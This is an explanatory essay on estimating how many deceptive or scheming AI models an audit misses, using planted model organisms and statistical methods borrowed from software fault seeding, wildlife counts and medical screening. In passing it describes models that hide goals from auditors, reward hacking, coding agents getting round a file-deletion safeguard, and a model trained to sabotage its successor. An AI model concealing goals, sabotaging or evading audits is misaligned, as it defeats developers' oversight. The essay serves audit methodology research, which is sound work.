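# Calibrating detection rates for AI deception with planted known positives

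## What planted cases are for

Calibration with planted cases measures how much a search misses. The organisers hide known positives among the items to be searched and count how many the searchers find. Software testers have used the method on bugs, and organisations have used it on their own staff. More recently, AI researchers have begun to apply it to language models to learn how often a search for deceptive models would miss one.

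Planted cases address a problem that all searches share. When a developer examines a new model for concealed goals and finds none, the model may have none, or the examination may have been too weak to find one. The developer cannot tell which from the report, because it does not show how well the search detects concealed goals.

When a proofreader returns the proofs of a book without a single correction, the editor can't tell whether the text was clean or the reading careless. Before sending out the next set, she adds twenty misprints of her own and keeps a list. If the proofreader marks eighteen of them and nothing else, the rest of the text is probably close to clean. If he marks only four and nothing else, the lack of other marks is very weak evidence that the rest is clean. The share of true cases that a search finds is its catch rate (also called sensitivity or recall), which is 90%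 in the first case and 20% in the second. The editor also needs the false alarm rate, the share of clean items that the search wrongly flags, because a proofreader who circled every word would catch all twenty misprints without showing her which words were wrong.

*CleanScore* (2026), a study of audits that check whether language models do better on the public form of test questions, shows how misleading a report that finds nothing can be. The researchers planted an artificial ten-point advantage in simulated audits of 200 questions each. Their strict rule for declaring an advantage detected it in 5% of the audits on one benchmark and 11% on another, while a simpler rule detected it in 96% and 100% in the same simulation. With no advantage planted, the strict rule raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits. A negative finding under the strict rule would therefore have meant almost nothing,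 although a positive one would have deserved trust. In response, the researchers planned a larger audit.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Make cases of known status. The editor writes the misprints herself and records where they are.
2. Hide them among ordinary items, so that the searchers cannot tell which items are planted.
3. Run the usual search, with the people, tools and time that it would normally have.
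4. Count the hits and the false alarms.
5. Carry the catch rate over to the cases that nobody planted.

Organisers can make mistakes in any of the first four steps, but they can check their own work on each. Carrying the rate over, however, assumes that the search catches naturally arising cases about as often as planted ones, and none of the preceding steps tests that assumption.

Suppose the editor plants only swapped letters ("hte" for "the"), while the author's own errors are wrong dates and a missing "not". The proofreader may catch nine in ten of the swapped letters and hardly any of the author's errors. Planting two hundred swapped letters instead of twenty would measure the first rate more precisely, but it would not show how often the proofreader catches the author's errors. To check directly whether the two rates match, the editor would need a complete list of the author's real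 errors in some text, and if she could produce such lists she would have little need for planted misprints.

### Scheming and what resembles it

In AI safety, the cases that matter most are models that scheme, meaning that they hide their real goals from their developers in order to pursue them later. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares scheming to the behavior of a stock trader who earns more by breaking the law and hides the evidence. To an observer, he looks as law-abiding as an honest colleague and better at the job. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which reports the same joint project, lists what a model would need to scheme: goals its developer did not intend, consistent pursuit of those goals across many situations, and enough knowledge of its own situation to act on it.

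Writers define scheming differently. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserved the word for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, requires only covertness and misalignment, and so includes coding agents that got round a safeguard against deleting files. The critique *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) breaks the term into separate claims: that a system has goals people do not want, that it tends to pursue them of its own accord, and that it knows they are unwanted and uses subterfuge. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The definition matters when building a planted case, because a model that meets the broad definition may lack the long-range purpose that makes scheming in the narrow sense alarming.

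Plain mistakes fall outside every version. A model that invents a legal citation produces a falsehood that serves no further aim. Reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, is a closer case. For example, a coding model given an impossible problem may write a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. Such a model may not try to hide what it did, and its aim, if it has one, ends with the score. Carlsmith points out that a model interested only in its present reward may still fake good conduct to get it, so its behaviour can overlap with a schemer's. The difference is that a schemer behaves well now for the sake of something later. Openly harmful acts, such as writing malicious software for anyone who asks, are the easiest to separate because anyone who reads the transcript can see them.

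These distinctions matter because developers can fix ordinary failures by finding the bad outputs and training against them until they stop. With scheming, as OpenAI observes, the bad outputs also stop if the model has only learned to conceal its aims better. An audit report may then be empty partly because the model hid what the auditors were looking for.

The same distinctions make it harder to create cases of known status. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argued that researchers cannot test a deception detector without examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks such examples. An opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice looks more like the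 opossum, so catching it shows that a search can detect reflexive deception, but not necessarily the poker player's kind. Researchers who train a model to deceive know what training they gave it, but they must still find out what the training produced, for example by changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

### Training, activations and audits

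A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights using examples. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which adapts an existing model to a task or changes how it behaves. Developers choose the data and the rewards but don't write the model's goals into it directly, and the resulting tendencies are spread through the weights in a form that nobody can simply read.

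A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a prompt into an answer. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while its activations change with every word. Investigators want to read the activations because they sometimes carry traces of a subject that the answer leaves out. Individual units in the network rarely match a human concept cleanly, as Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains, so researchers use tools that recombine the activations into "features" that are easier to interpret. White-box methods read or alter activations or weights, while black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

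An alignment audit investigates a model for undesired goals or behaviours, usually before release, and may use either sort of method. Unlike an ordinary audit, it has no written standard to check conduct against, and the auditors do not know in advance what they are looking for.

A planted model is one that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal or behaviour. Researchers also call it a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built one for practice. Its researchers taught the model that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, make certain exploitable errors, such as favouring any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors and never to admit why. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model and filed reports, which the trainers graded. Three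 teams found the hidden goal. Researchers call this kind of test an auditing game. The trainers must know the hidden goal, because otherwise nobody could mark the reports right or wrong.

This game does not fully meet the five steps. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and each received only that one, so the exercise could produce hits but not a false alarm rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 planted models with fourteen different hidden behaviours, and replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. But all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the agent is told to identify it, and it can submit ten guesses, any one of which counts as a hit if correct. An auditor checking a model before a real release doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has nobody to pick out the right guess from ten.

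Adding clean models would help, though it is hard to certify a model as clean. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the quirks their base model already had, so an agent may report a real fault and get no credit for it.

### Three uses, and what each one needs

Researchers plant cases to show that a method can work at all, to compare two methods, or to estimate how much a search has missed. The purpose determines how closely the planted cases must resemble naturally arising ones.

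*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay that argued for building planted models, describes a scale of realism. At one end, researchers steer a model heavily towards a bad behaviour, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the other end, the behaviour emerges even though developers are actively trying to avoid it, which gives some evidence of how likely such failures are. The unrealistic end is often enough to show that a detection method can work, because finding one well-hidden goal proves that the method can find hidden goals.

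Even this modest use requires that the method succeed for the right reason. In the Anthropic game, the most successful team searched the model's features using a prompt about an AI with concerning behaviours, and soon reached the training documents about grader errors. The researchers at first thought they had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Later, they ran an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same prompt, and it found such documents equally well. Planting the goal had left a small amount of incriminating text in the training data, which might not exist for a model that acquired its goal in some other way. A harder test did separate the two approaches. Starting from an omelette recipe that included chocolate, the text search found only more recipes, while the features still pointed to grader errors.

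Comparing methods requires more, because the ranking on planted cases has to hold for naturally arising ones, even if the catch rates don't. Suppose one tool catches 60% of planted models and another catches 30%. If both catch naturally arising cases half as often, their rates fall to 30% and 15%, and the first tool is still better. The comparison becomes unreliable when the planting method favours one of the tools. This is a real concern, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped on their easier planted models often hurt performance on the harder ones. They recommend testing on models planted in several different ways, which is sensible, but it protects the ranking only across the planting methods that have been tried.

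An estimate of how many cases a search missed is reliable only if the search catches planted and natural cases at about the same rate. A difference between the two rates can make the estimate badly wrong even if it doesn't change how two tools rank. If a search has found ten real cases, a catch rate of 90% implies that it missed about one, while a rate of 30% implies that it missed about twenty-three. The planted cases must also have the same spread of difficulty as the natural ones. Hard cases matter most because they make up most of what a search misses, and they are also the ones an organiser is least likely to think of planting.

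Unlike a misprint, a schemer would adjust to the search. Carlsmith stresses that schemers pretend to be aligned on the tests meant to reveal their motives, so a faithful planted case would have to copy this reaction to scrutiny as well as the goal. Planted models so far copy it only in part. Apollo Research describes a model that the researchers trained to secretly sabotage its successor, and whose hidden goal was largely suppressed by further training. The researchers had not tried to make the model resist that further training, and they say that a model which did resist might have weakened the result. Sheshadri and colleagues did train their models to withhold confessions, but they warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerged diffusely, which would make planted models easier to catch. They also say that nobody knows which way of planting comes closest to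 the difficulty of auditing future models. Until someone does, a 90% catch rate on planted models could correspond to almost any catch rate on real schemers.

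## Estimating missed cases from a catch rate

The arithmetic for estimating missed cases comes from counting fish. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter of a software-testing textbook, describes a lake where wildlife officers net 1,000 chub, tag them and put them back. Over the next few weeks, anglers catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. That is one in twenty of the tagged fish, so if the anglers caught untagged chub at the same rate, the lake held about 6,000 of them.

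Planted faults play the part of the tagged fish. Write S for the number of planted cases, s for the number of those that the search finds, n for the number of natural cases it finds, and N for the unknown number of natural cases. If the search catches both kinds equally often, then s/S and n/N are estimates of the same catch rate, and setting them equal gives

N ≈ n × S / s.

The number missed is N − n. In an example from Cameron's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (2013), testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 real faults, of which 81 remain. The 27 planted faults that the testers missed must also be removed before the program ships.

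Ashbridge and Goudie (2009), in *Conditionally Unbiased Estimation of Population Size Under Plant-Capture*, reach the same formula from probability theory. Once the search has made n + s finds, the chance that they split into n natural and s planted cases is

C(N, n) × C(S, s) / C(N + S, n + s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The catch rate itself has dropped out of this expression, and the value of N that makes the observed split most likely is approximately nS/s. The formula breaks down when the search finds no planted case, because s is then zero. Ashbridge and Goudie therefore use (S + 1)n / (s + 1), which gives 299 in Cameron's example. If a search found five natural cases and none of ten planted ones, the modified formula would give 55, but that figure deserves little trust, since the data would put hardly any upper limit on the total.

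### Sampling error and the detectability ratio

A catch rate estimated from finding 73 of 100 planted faults is uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 64% to 81%, which puts the number of real faults between about 271 and 345. Chance also affects how many real faults the testers found, so the full range is slightly wider. Planting more faults reduces the uncertainty in the catch rate. If the testers had found 7,300 of 10,000, that uncertainty would change the estimated total by only about four faults either way.

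A difference between planted and natural cases does much more damage. The detectability ratio, r, is the catch rate on natural cases divided by the catch rate on planted ones, for one search method. The corrected estimate is

N ≈ n × S / (r × s).

If the testers catch real faults half as often as planted ones, r is 0.5, and the 219 real faults they found imply 600 in total. The number missed rises from 81 to 381.

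| r | Catch rate on real faults | Estimated total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 250 | 31 |
| 1 | 73% | 300 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 375 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 600 | 381 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 1,200 | 981 |

The counts are the same in every row, so we can't use them to tell which row is right. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999), in *Sensitivity-analysis and estimating number-of-faults in removal debugging*, built an estimator that treats the ratio between the two detection rates as known, examined what happens when the assumed ratio is wrong, and concluded that information about the ratio is crucial. A ratio far from 1 does no harm if the organisers know it, because they can divide by it.

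Repeated searches can provide some information about r. Ashbridge and Goudie cite a statistical test of whether planted cases behave like the target population. If organisers run a search several times on the same population, they can compare how often natural cases are caught again with how often planted cases are. However, the data will not include natural cases that the search can never catch.

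Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks face the same difficulty. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), written for NASA, requires artificial flaws to give signals no stronger than those of natural flaws. If the artificial flaws are harder to find than natural ones, r is greater than 1 and the formula overstates the number of missed cracks, which is the safer mistake. If machine-cut notches give a different signal from natural cracks, engineers may need a "transfer function" to convert between the two signals. Both approaches require knowing what signals natural cracks give. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI systems that came to scheme on their own, and researchers disagree about whether r would be above or below 1 for them.

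### Where the assumptions fail

Equal detectability requires planted and real cases to have the same average catch rate, but some cases can be harder to find than others. Imagine a program with 150 easy faults, which testers catch 90% of the time, and 150 hard ones, which they catch 30% of the time. They find 135 easy faults and 45 hard ones, 180 in all, and 105 of the 120 they miss are hard. If the organiser planted 100 easy faults, the testers would catch 90 and she would estimate a total of 200. If she planted 50 of each kind, they would catch 60 and she would correctly estimate 300. A planted set with the wrong mix of easy and hard faults gives the wrong average even if each planted fault is a perfect copy of a real one.

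Fewster (2015) observes that estimates of animal populations are often sensitive to differences in how easily individuals are caught. For software faults, Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, suggest sorting the faults into more uniform groups so that each can have its own estimate. This helps only if the organisers have planted at least one known positive in every group.

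The detections must also be independent, so that finding one case does not change the chance of finding another. If an organiser puts fifty planted faults in one module, the testers will find most of them or none, depending on whether they open that module. The fifty faults then provide about as much information as one or two. Searchers for the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 faced a similar dependence. The aircraft carried two acoustic beacons, each with an estimated 80% chance of surviving the crash, and a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of hearing any one working beacon. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, calculated a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently. If they sat so close together that both would survive or both would fail, the chance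 was 72%.

Planted cases must not interact with the natural ones or with the search. In software, one fault can mask the effect of another, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Searchers can also learn from the planted cases. A tester who finds three planted faults in the same style may start looking for that style, which raises the catch rate on the remaining planted faults but not on real ones. *Fault-Based Testing* compares tests aimed at particular planted faults to special bait for chub, and warns that neither allows a valid estimate of the whole population.

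Finally, the organisers must know for certain which finds were planted. If they mistake ten of Cameron's 73 planted finds for real ones, n rises to 229 and s falls to 63, so the estimate rises from 300 to 363. If they mistake ten real finds for planted ones, it falls to 252. Misidentification can cause much larger errors in wildlife surveys. Lukacs and Burnham (2005) cite a study that identified wolves by their DNA, where the rate of genotyping errors could have biased the population estimate by 5.5 times the true number. A list of line numbers is usually enough to identify planted bugs. With planted models, it is harder to tell which quirks were planted, because the base model may already have had some.

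### How many cases to plant

If an audit exposes all three planted saboteurs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its catch rate is only about 37%. This is the lowest catch rate still reasonably compatible with three successes in a row. A search with catch rate c succeeds three times in a row with probability c³, which equals 5% when c is about 0.37. In general, when a search finds all S planted cases, the bound is the S-th root of 0.05, so finding ten out of ten gives a bound of about 74%.

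It takes 29 planted cases, all caught, to support a catch rate of at least 90%. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, from the standards organisation ASTM, describes how the aerospace industry uses this number to qualify inspectors. An inspector must find a crack-like defect of a given size in all 29 independent trials. An inspector who misses one may get 17 more trials, and passes by finding the defect in all of them, for a total of 45 out of 46.

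Good inspectors often fail this test. One who finds 95% of such defects would catch all of the first 29 only 23% of the time, and would pass only 37% of the time even with the second chance. The second chance also makes the test slightly more lenient than its stated confidence suggests. An inspector whose true rate was exactly 90% would pass about 7% of the time, rather than 5%. An AI developer who adopted this standard would therefore need many planted models, and would often reject audit methods that were good enough.

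All 29 trials must also involve the same type and size of defect, because the calculation assumes a single catch rate. Likewise, success on 29 models with one kind of planted goal supports a claim only about that kind of goal.

Organisers with fewer than 29 planted models can't make up the difference by searching each one repeatedly. Koshti and colleagues apply the same rule in metal inspection, where repeat measurements on the same flawed specimens do not count as new specimens. If an automated auditor examines three planted models ten times each and succeeds every time, treating the results as 30 independent trials gives a lower bound of 90%. But the auditor may succeed every time on some models and fail every time on others. In that case, runs after the first on each model add no information, and the bound is still 37%. Repeated runs show how consistently the auditor performs on those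 three models, but not how it would do on a fourth.

Models that share a planted behaviour can have the same problem. The 56 models in *AuditBench* have only 14 hidden behaviours between them. If the behaviour largely determines how hard a model is to catch, the effective sample size for estimating the catch rate on a new behaviour is closer to 14 than to 56.

Smaller samples can be enough when the search produces a graded signal instead of a plain hit or miss. Koshti and colleagues recommend at least ten flawed specimens and at least 40 measurements where there is no flaw. The method assumes that the signals follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with ten specimens. An audit tool that gave each model a suspicion score could use the same approach, but it would have to make the same assumption.

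How much planting helps also depends on the strength of the search. Lloyd and colleagues compared ways to estimate the number of faults in a program, assuming that every detection took the same effort. When testing had already revealed around two thirds of the faults, and testers removed each fault as they found it, planting did not improve the estimate. When testing had revealed few of the faults, even a small number of planted ones made the estimate much more precise.

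### Correcting for false alarms

The formula so far treats every detection as real. Software testers can usually confirm a bug by having a programmer look at the code. An auditor who flags a model as a possible schemer may have no way to confirm it, and some flagged models will not be schemers.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the correction for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Let p be the true share of cases, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The flagged items are the true cases that the search catches plus the clean items that it wrongly flags:

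flagged share = c × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (c − f).

If a search flags 10% of models, with a catch rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the estimated prevalence is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. But if the 0.9 comes from planted cases that are twice as likely to be caught as natural ones, the true catch rate is 0.45 and the estimate rises to 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%. In a batch of 1,000 models, the estimated number of true cases rises from about 59 to 125, and the number the search misses rises from about six to about 69.

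The correction needs a good estimate of the false alarm rate, especially when true cases are rare. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had checked the test on 221 infected and 32 uninfected people, with one false alarm among the 32. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it is hardly distinguishable from zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from having checked so few uninfected people. Organisers who plant many schemers but include only a handful of clean models would get a similarly uncertain estimate.

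A perfect record on clean items needs the same caution as a perfect record on planted ones. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) tell surgeons that if an event has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. A search that raises no false alarm on 60 clean models may therefore still have a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

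The correction sometimes produces an impossible answer. With the rates above, a search that flagged only 3% of models would give an estimated prevalence of minus 2.4%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the assumed rates do not apply. Edwards and colleagues stress that both rates must be "transportable" from the study that measured them to the one that uses them. A detectability ratio other than 1 means the rates are not transportable, but the resulting estimate is usually still plausible.

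### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no natural cases, n is zero, and the planting formula gives an estimate of zero no matter how weak the search was. A developer examining a single new model also has no population to count. The question is then how much a clean result should lower the probability that the model schemes.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Suppose the developer starts with a probability p that the model schemes, and the search never flags a clean model. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

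p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance that the model schemes and the search misses it. If the probability of scheming starts at 10%, a clean result lowers it to 1.1% at a catch rate of 0.9, but only to 5.8% at a catch rate of 0.45. A developer using the 37% lower bound from three planted models would get 6.6%. False alarms matter less here, since a 5% false alarm rate would raise the 1.1% and 5.8% figures only to 1.2% and 6.0%.

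Stone and colleagues used the same rule on a map of the ocean floor. After each failed search, they multiplied the probability of every location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. Two ships had spent 31 days listening for the wreck's beacons, and the researchers estimated a 77% chance of detection within range of the ships' tracks. Because the ships heard nothing, the update shifted probability away from the area they had covered, but the wreck was there. When investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

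The researchers had suspected that the beacons had failed and had drawn a second map on that assumption, which gave the wreck's actual position a high probability. In hindsight, they write, they should have calculated the probabilities of the wreck's location and of beacon failure together, so that detecting no signal counted as evidence about both.

Repeating a search is also less informative if there are some schemers it can never catch. A search with an average catch rate of 0.45 may have a 45% chance of catching any schemer on each run, or it may have a 90% chance of catching each schemer in one half and no chance of catching the others. In both cases, one clean result lowers the probability of scheming from 10% to 5.8%. Ten clean results lower it to about 0.03% in the first case, if the runs are independent. In the second case, it levels off at about 5.3%, however many times the developer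 repeats the search.

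## Seeded faults and real faults in software

Organisers can correct for the detectability ratio only if somebody has measured it, and researchers have come closest to measuring it in software. Programmers keep records of the bugs they fix, so a researcher can put an old bug back into a program, plant artificial ones alongside it and see which of them the tests catch.

### From radar screens to program errors

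The idea of seeding faults came from air defence. Operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch, looking for rare events such as an unidentified aircraft. Tests showed that they stayed alert only if false targets appeared on the screen from time to time. Because the system had produced those targets, it could also use them to estimate each operator's performance.

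Gerald Weinberg suggested the same treatment for programmers in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1970), under the name "bebugging". A system would put random errors into a program and hide their locations from the programmer. The programmer would then know that the program contained errors he had not made, which Weinberg thought would motivate him and make him less overconfident. Weinberg also saw that how fast the programmer found the planted errors could indicate how fast he was removing unknown ones. But Weinberg admitted that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as SAGE could imitate an aircraft.

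In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM made estimation the main purpose of seeding faults. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe how one member of a testing team seeded errors and another tried to find them. An unrealistic bug can still keep a programmer alert, but the estimate depends on seeded faults being representative of actual ones, which Cameron gives as the method's premise.

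### Testing the assumptions

Knight and Ammann (1985) tested error seeding in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They started with 17 Pascal programs that programmers had written independently to do the same job. They made 408 copies, an average of 24 per program, and seeded one error in each. Because no copy contained two seeded errors, any interference between errors had to involve an error that was already there.

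They measured difficulty by mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before an error makes it fail. This reflects how readily an error causes a failure when the program runs, not how easily a person reading the code would notice it.

A summary of the work, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports what happened to three assumptions behind the method:

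- **Seeded and original errors are about equally hard to find.** This assumption survived. Some seeded errors were arbitrarily hard to find, and so were some of the original ones.
- **All errors of one type are equally hard to find.** This assumption failed.
- **Errors do not interfere with each other.** This assumption failed too, because a seeded error occasionally corrected an original one.

The support for the first assumption is weaker than it seems. The estimate depends on how hard the errors are to find on average, and two sets of errors can have very different averages even if both range from trivial to almost invisible.

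Because the second assumption fails, an organiser cannot make a set realistic just by planting the same types of error that programmers make, in the same proportions. Errors of the same type can differ in how hard they are to find. One wrong loop limit may crash the program on its first run, while another causes a failure only on a rare input.

A seeded error can repair an original one. If a loop stops one step too early and the seeder happens to raise its limit by one, the loop becomes correct. The organiser's list then includes a planted fault that no tester could find, and the program has one fewer real fault. Despite these failures, the summary concludes that seeding can be useful if the underlying model accounts for the results.

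### The size of a fault

In *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, Offutt and Hayes (1995) proposed an explanation for why similar-looking faults differ so much in how hard they are to detect. They distinguished a fault's syntactic size from its semantic size. Syntactic size is the smallest number of statements or symbols that must be changed to correct the fault. Semantic size is the share of possible inputs for which the fault makes the program give a wrong output.

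A minus sign in place of a plus sign is a tiny syntactic fault, but in a loop that updates every number in a list, it makes the output wrong for every input. Calculating the mean instead of the median is a much larger syntactic fault, but the mean and median are equal for many lists, so the semantic fault may be small.

People who seed faults often choose syntactically small ones because they are simpler to define and manage. If these faults are semantically large, the tests catch them easily and seem better than they are. Offutt and Hayes therefore proposed treating a seeded set as realistic if its semantic sizes are distributed like those of real faults. A researcher can check this by running many test cases and counting how many expose each fault.

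This gives organisers a definite standard, but it applies only to searches that run the program. It also requires a collection of real faults to measure, and little such data existed in 1995.

### Mutation testing against real faults

Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic operator, a reversed condition or a deleted statement. Programmers call the altered copies mutants and say a test "kills" a mutant when it exposes the change. The mutation score of a test suite (a collection of tests) is the share of mutants it kills, which is its catch rate on planted faults.

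Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Researchers should leave these out of the score, but no algorithm can identify all of them.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with 38 real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585. On average, a suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. The detectability ratio was therefore about 1.02, close enough to 1 for most purposes.

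They also studied seven small programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, mostly without knowledge of one another's work. These people had tried to make the faults as realistic as possible. Test suites caught far fewer of the hand-seeded faults than of the mutants in the same programs, with an average gap of 22 percentage points and a range of 6 to 34. The small programs had no real faults on record, so the researchers compared their hand-seeded faults with the real faults in Space. On average, 14% of the test cases for Space exposed a given real fault, while 3.5% of the test cases for the small programs exposed a given hand-seeded one. They concluded that mutants resembled real faults and that the hand-seeded faults were harder to detect.

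According to a footnote, the researchers who built the hand-seeded set had discarded about 38% of their original faults because too many test cases detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. This selection at least partly explains why the remaining faults were harder, so the comparison is weak evidence about the faults people would plant without filtering. Calibrating with the filtered set would probably overestimate how many real faults were left.

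*Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, a follow-up by the same group, Andrews, Briand and colleagues, found the same agreement on Space with test suites chosen for how much of the code they exercised. The researchers expected the result to vary between environments and suggested adjusting the mutants to match. For example, if programmers have already reviewed the code thoroughly, only the harder faults are likely to remain, so testers should use only the hardest mutants. This addresses an unrepresentative mix of difficulties, but testers must first know how hard the remaining faults are.

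### Faults that no mutant resembles

Mutants and real faults can agree on average even if some real faults have no counterpart among the mutants. Just, Jalali and colleagues looked for such faults in five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code (*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, 2014). They generated 230,000 mutants and collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed.

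For each fault, the researchers built pairs of test suites that differed by one added or modified test, which allowed one suite to catch the fault that the other missed. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite that caught the fault should also kill more mutants. It did so in 362 of the 480 pairs, or 75%.

Some of those gains occurred because the new test ran code that no earlier test had reached, which can kill many mutants at once. Among the 258 pairs where the new test reached no additional code, the better suite killed more mutants in only 59%.

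The researchers found that 73% of the faults were linked to at least one mutant in this way. For the other 95, the better suite killed exactly the same mutants as the worse one, so the mutation score did not reflect the improvement. The researchers examined each of these faults by hand and judged that stronger versions of the existing types of change would deal with 25 of them, and new types with seven. In one of the 25, the programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and the mutation tool did not make this kind of change, which swaps one library method for a similar one.

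The researchers could see no suitable type of change for the remaining 63 faults. Adding more mutants of the usual kinds would not have helped with them.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found a statistically significant correlation between mutation score and the detection of real faults. They concluded that the correlation did not depend on how much of the code the tests covered, but they did not control for the number of tests in a suite. A larger suite tends to detect more mutants and more real faults, so mutation score and real-fault detection can be correlated even if mutants and real faults have little in common.

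Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, tested this explanation on 231 faults from the same Java collection and 68 from four C programs. When suites varied in size, most of the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). When the researchers compared suites of the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Their results without controlling for size agreed with those of Just and colleagues, so the two groups disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself.

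This result also differs from the Space result because the two studies asked different questions. Andrews and colleagues asked whether suites catch mutants and real faults at the same average rate. Papadakis and colleagues asked whether a suite that is better than others at catching mutants is also better at catching real faults. Suppose one suite catches 80% of mutants and 70% of real faults, while another catches 70% of mutants and 80% of real faults. Both averages are 75%, but anyone who used mutants to choose between the suites would choose the one that catches fewer real faults. Papadakis and colleagues cite a study by Namin and Kakarla that used Space and its 38 faults and found only a weak correlation.

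Neither result settles the matter for an organiser running one search, which can catch different shares of planted and real faults even if the averages over thousands of searches agree. In the Space experiment, individual suites caught between 65% and 82% of the mutants but between 53% and 97% of the real faults. Some of the wider spread is expected with only 38 real faults, but the spread means that a suite's mutation score could be a poor guide to the share of real faults it catches.

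Papadakis and colleagues still found value in mutation testing. They compared the 10% of test suites with the highest mutation scores to randomly chosen suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites detected real faults more often, by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. They found no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. Trying to kill more mutants can therefore help testers write better tests, even though the score is a poor measure of how many real faults those tests catch.

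They also found that most real faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. A mutation score weights every mutant equally, so the few informative ones hardly affect it. An organiser who knew which mutants these were could build an excellent planted set, but the researchers identified them by comparing mutants with real faults they already had.

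The real faults in all these studies are also a selected group, because somebody had found them. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce with a developer's test and isolate from other changes. If faults that nobody noticed are harder to catch, as seems likely, a ratio measured on known faults is too favourable for the unnoticed ones, which matter most when estimating how many faults remain.

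### Easy errors and hard ones

Aurigemma and Panko cite a 1998 finding by Malaiya and Denton that seeding had successfully estimated how many easy-to-find errors remained, but not how many hard-to-find ones. Such estimates may therefore be fair for errors that a little more testing would remove anyway, but poor for those most likely to survive it.

Aurigemma and Panko suggest that this may be because people tend to seed simple faults. They also note that seeders may not think of some errors that occur naturally, and that seeders' preconceptions can affect what they plant. Programmers don't know when they are making a real error, and such errors are hard to reproduce on purpose.

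Aurigemma and Panko encountered the problem in spreadsheets, where companies sell tools that flag suspicious cells. In an earlier study, Nixon and O'Hara seeded a corporate spreadsheet with 17 errors and found that four sets of tools detected between 27% and 84% of them. The best results roughly matched those of individual human inspectors. In another study, by Anderson, tools caught an average of 27% of 15 seeded errors and people caught 37%, but the rates varied widely by type of error. The tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, while people caught it 15% of the time. The tools never caught a typing error in the data, which people found 32% of the time.

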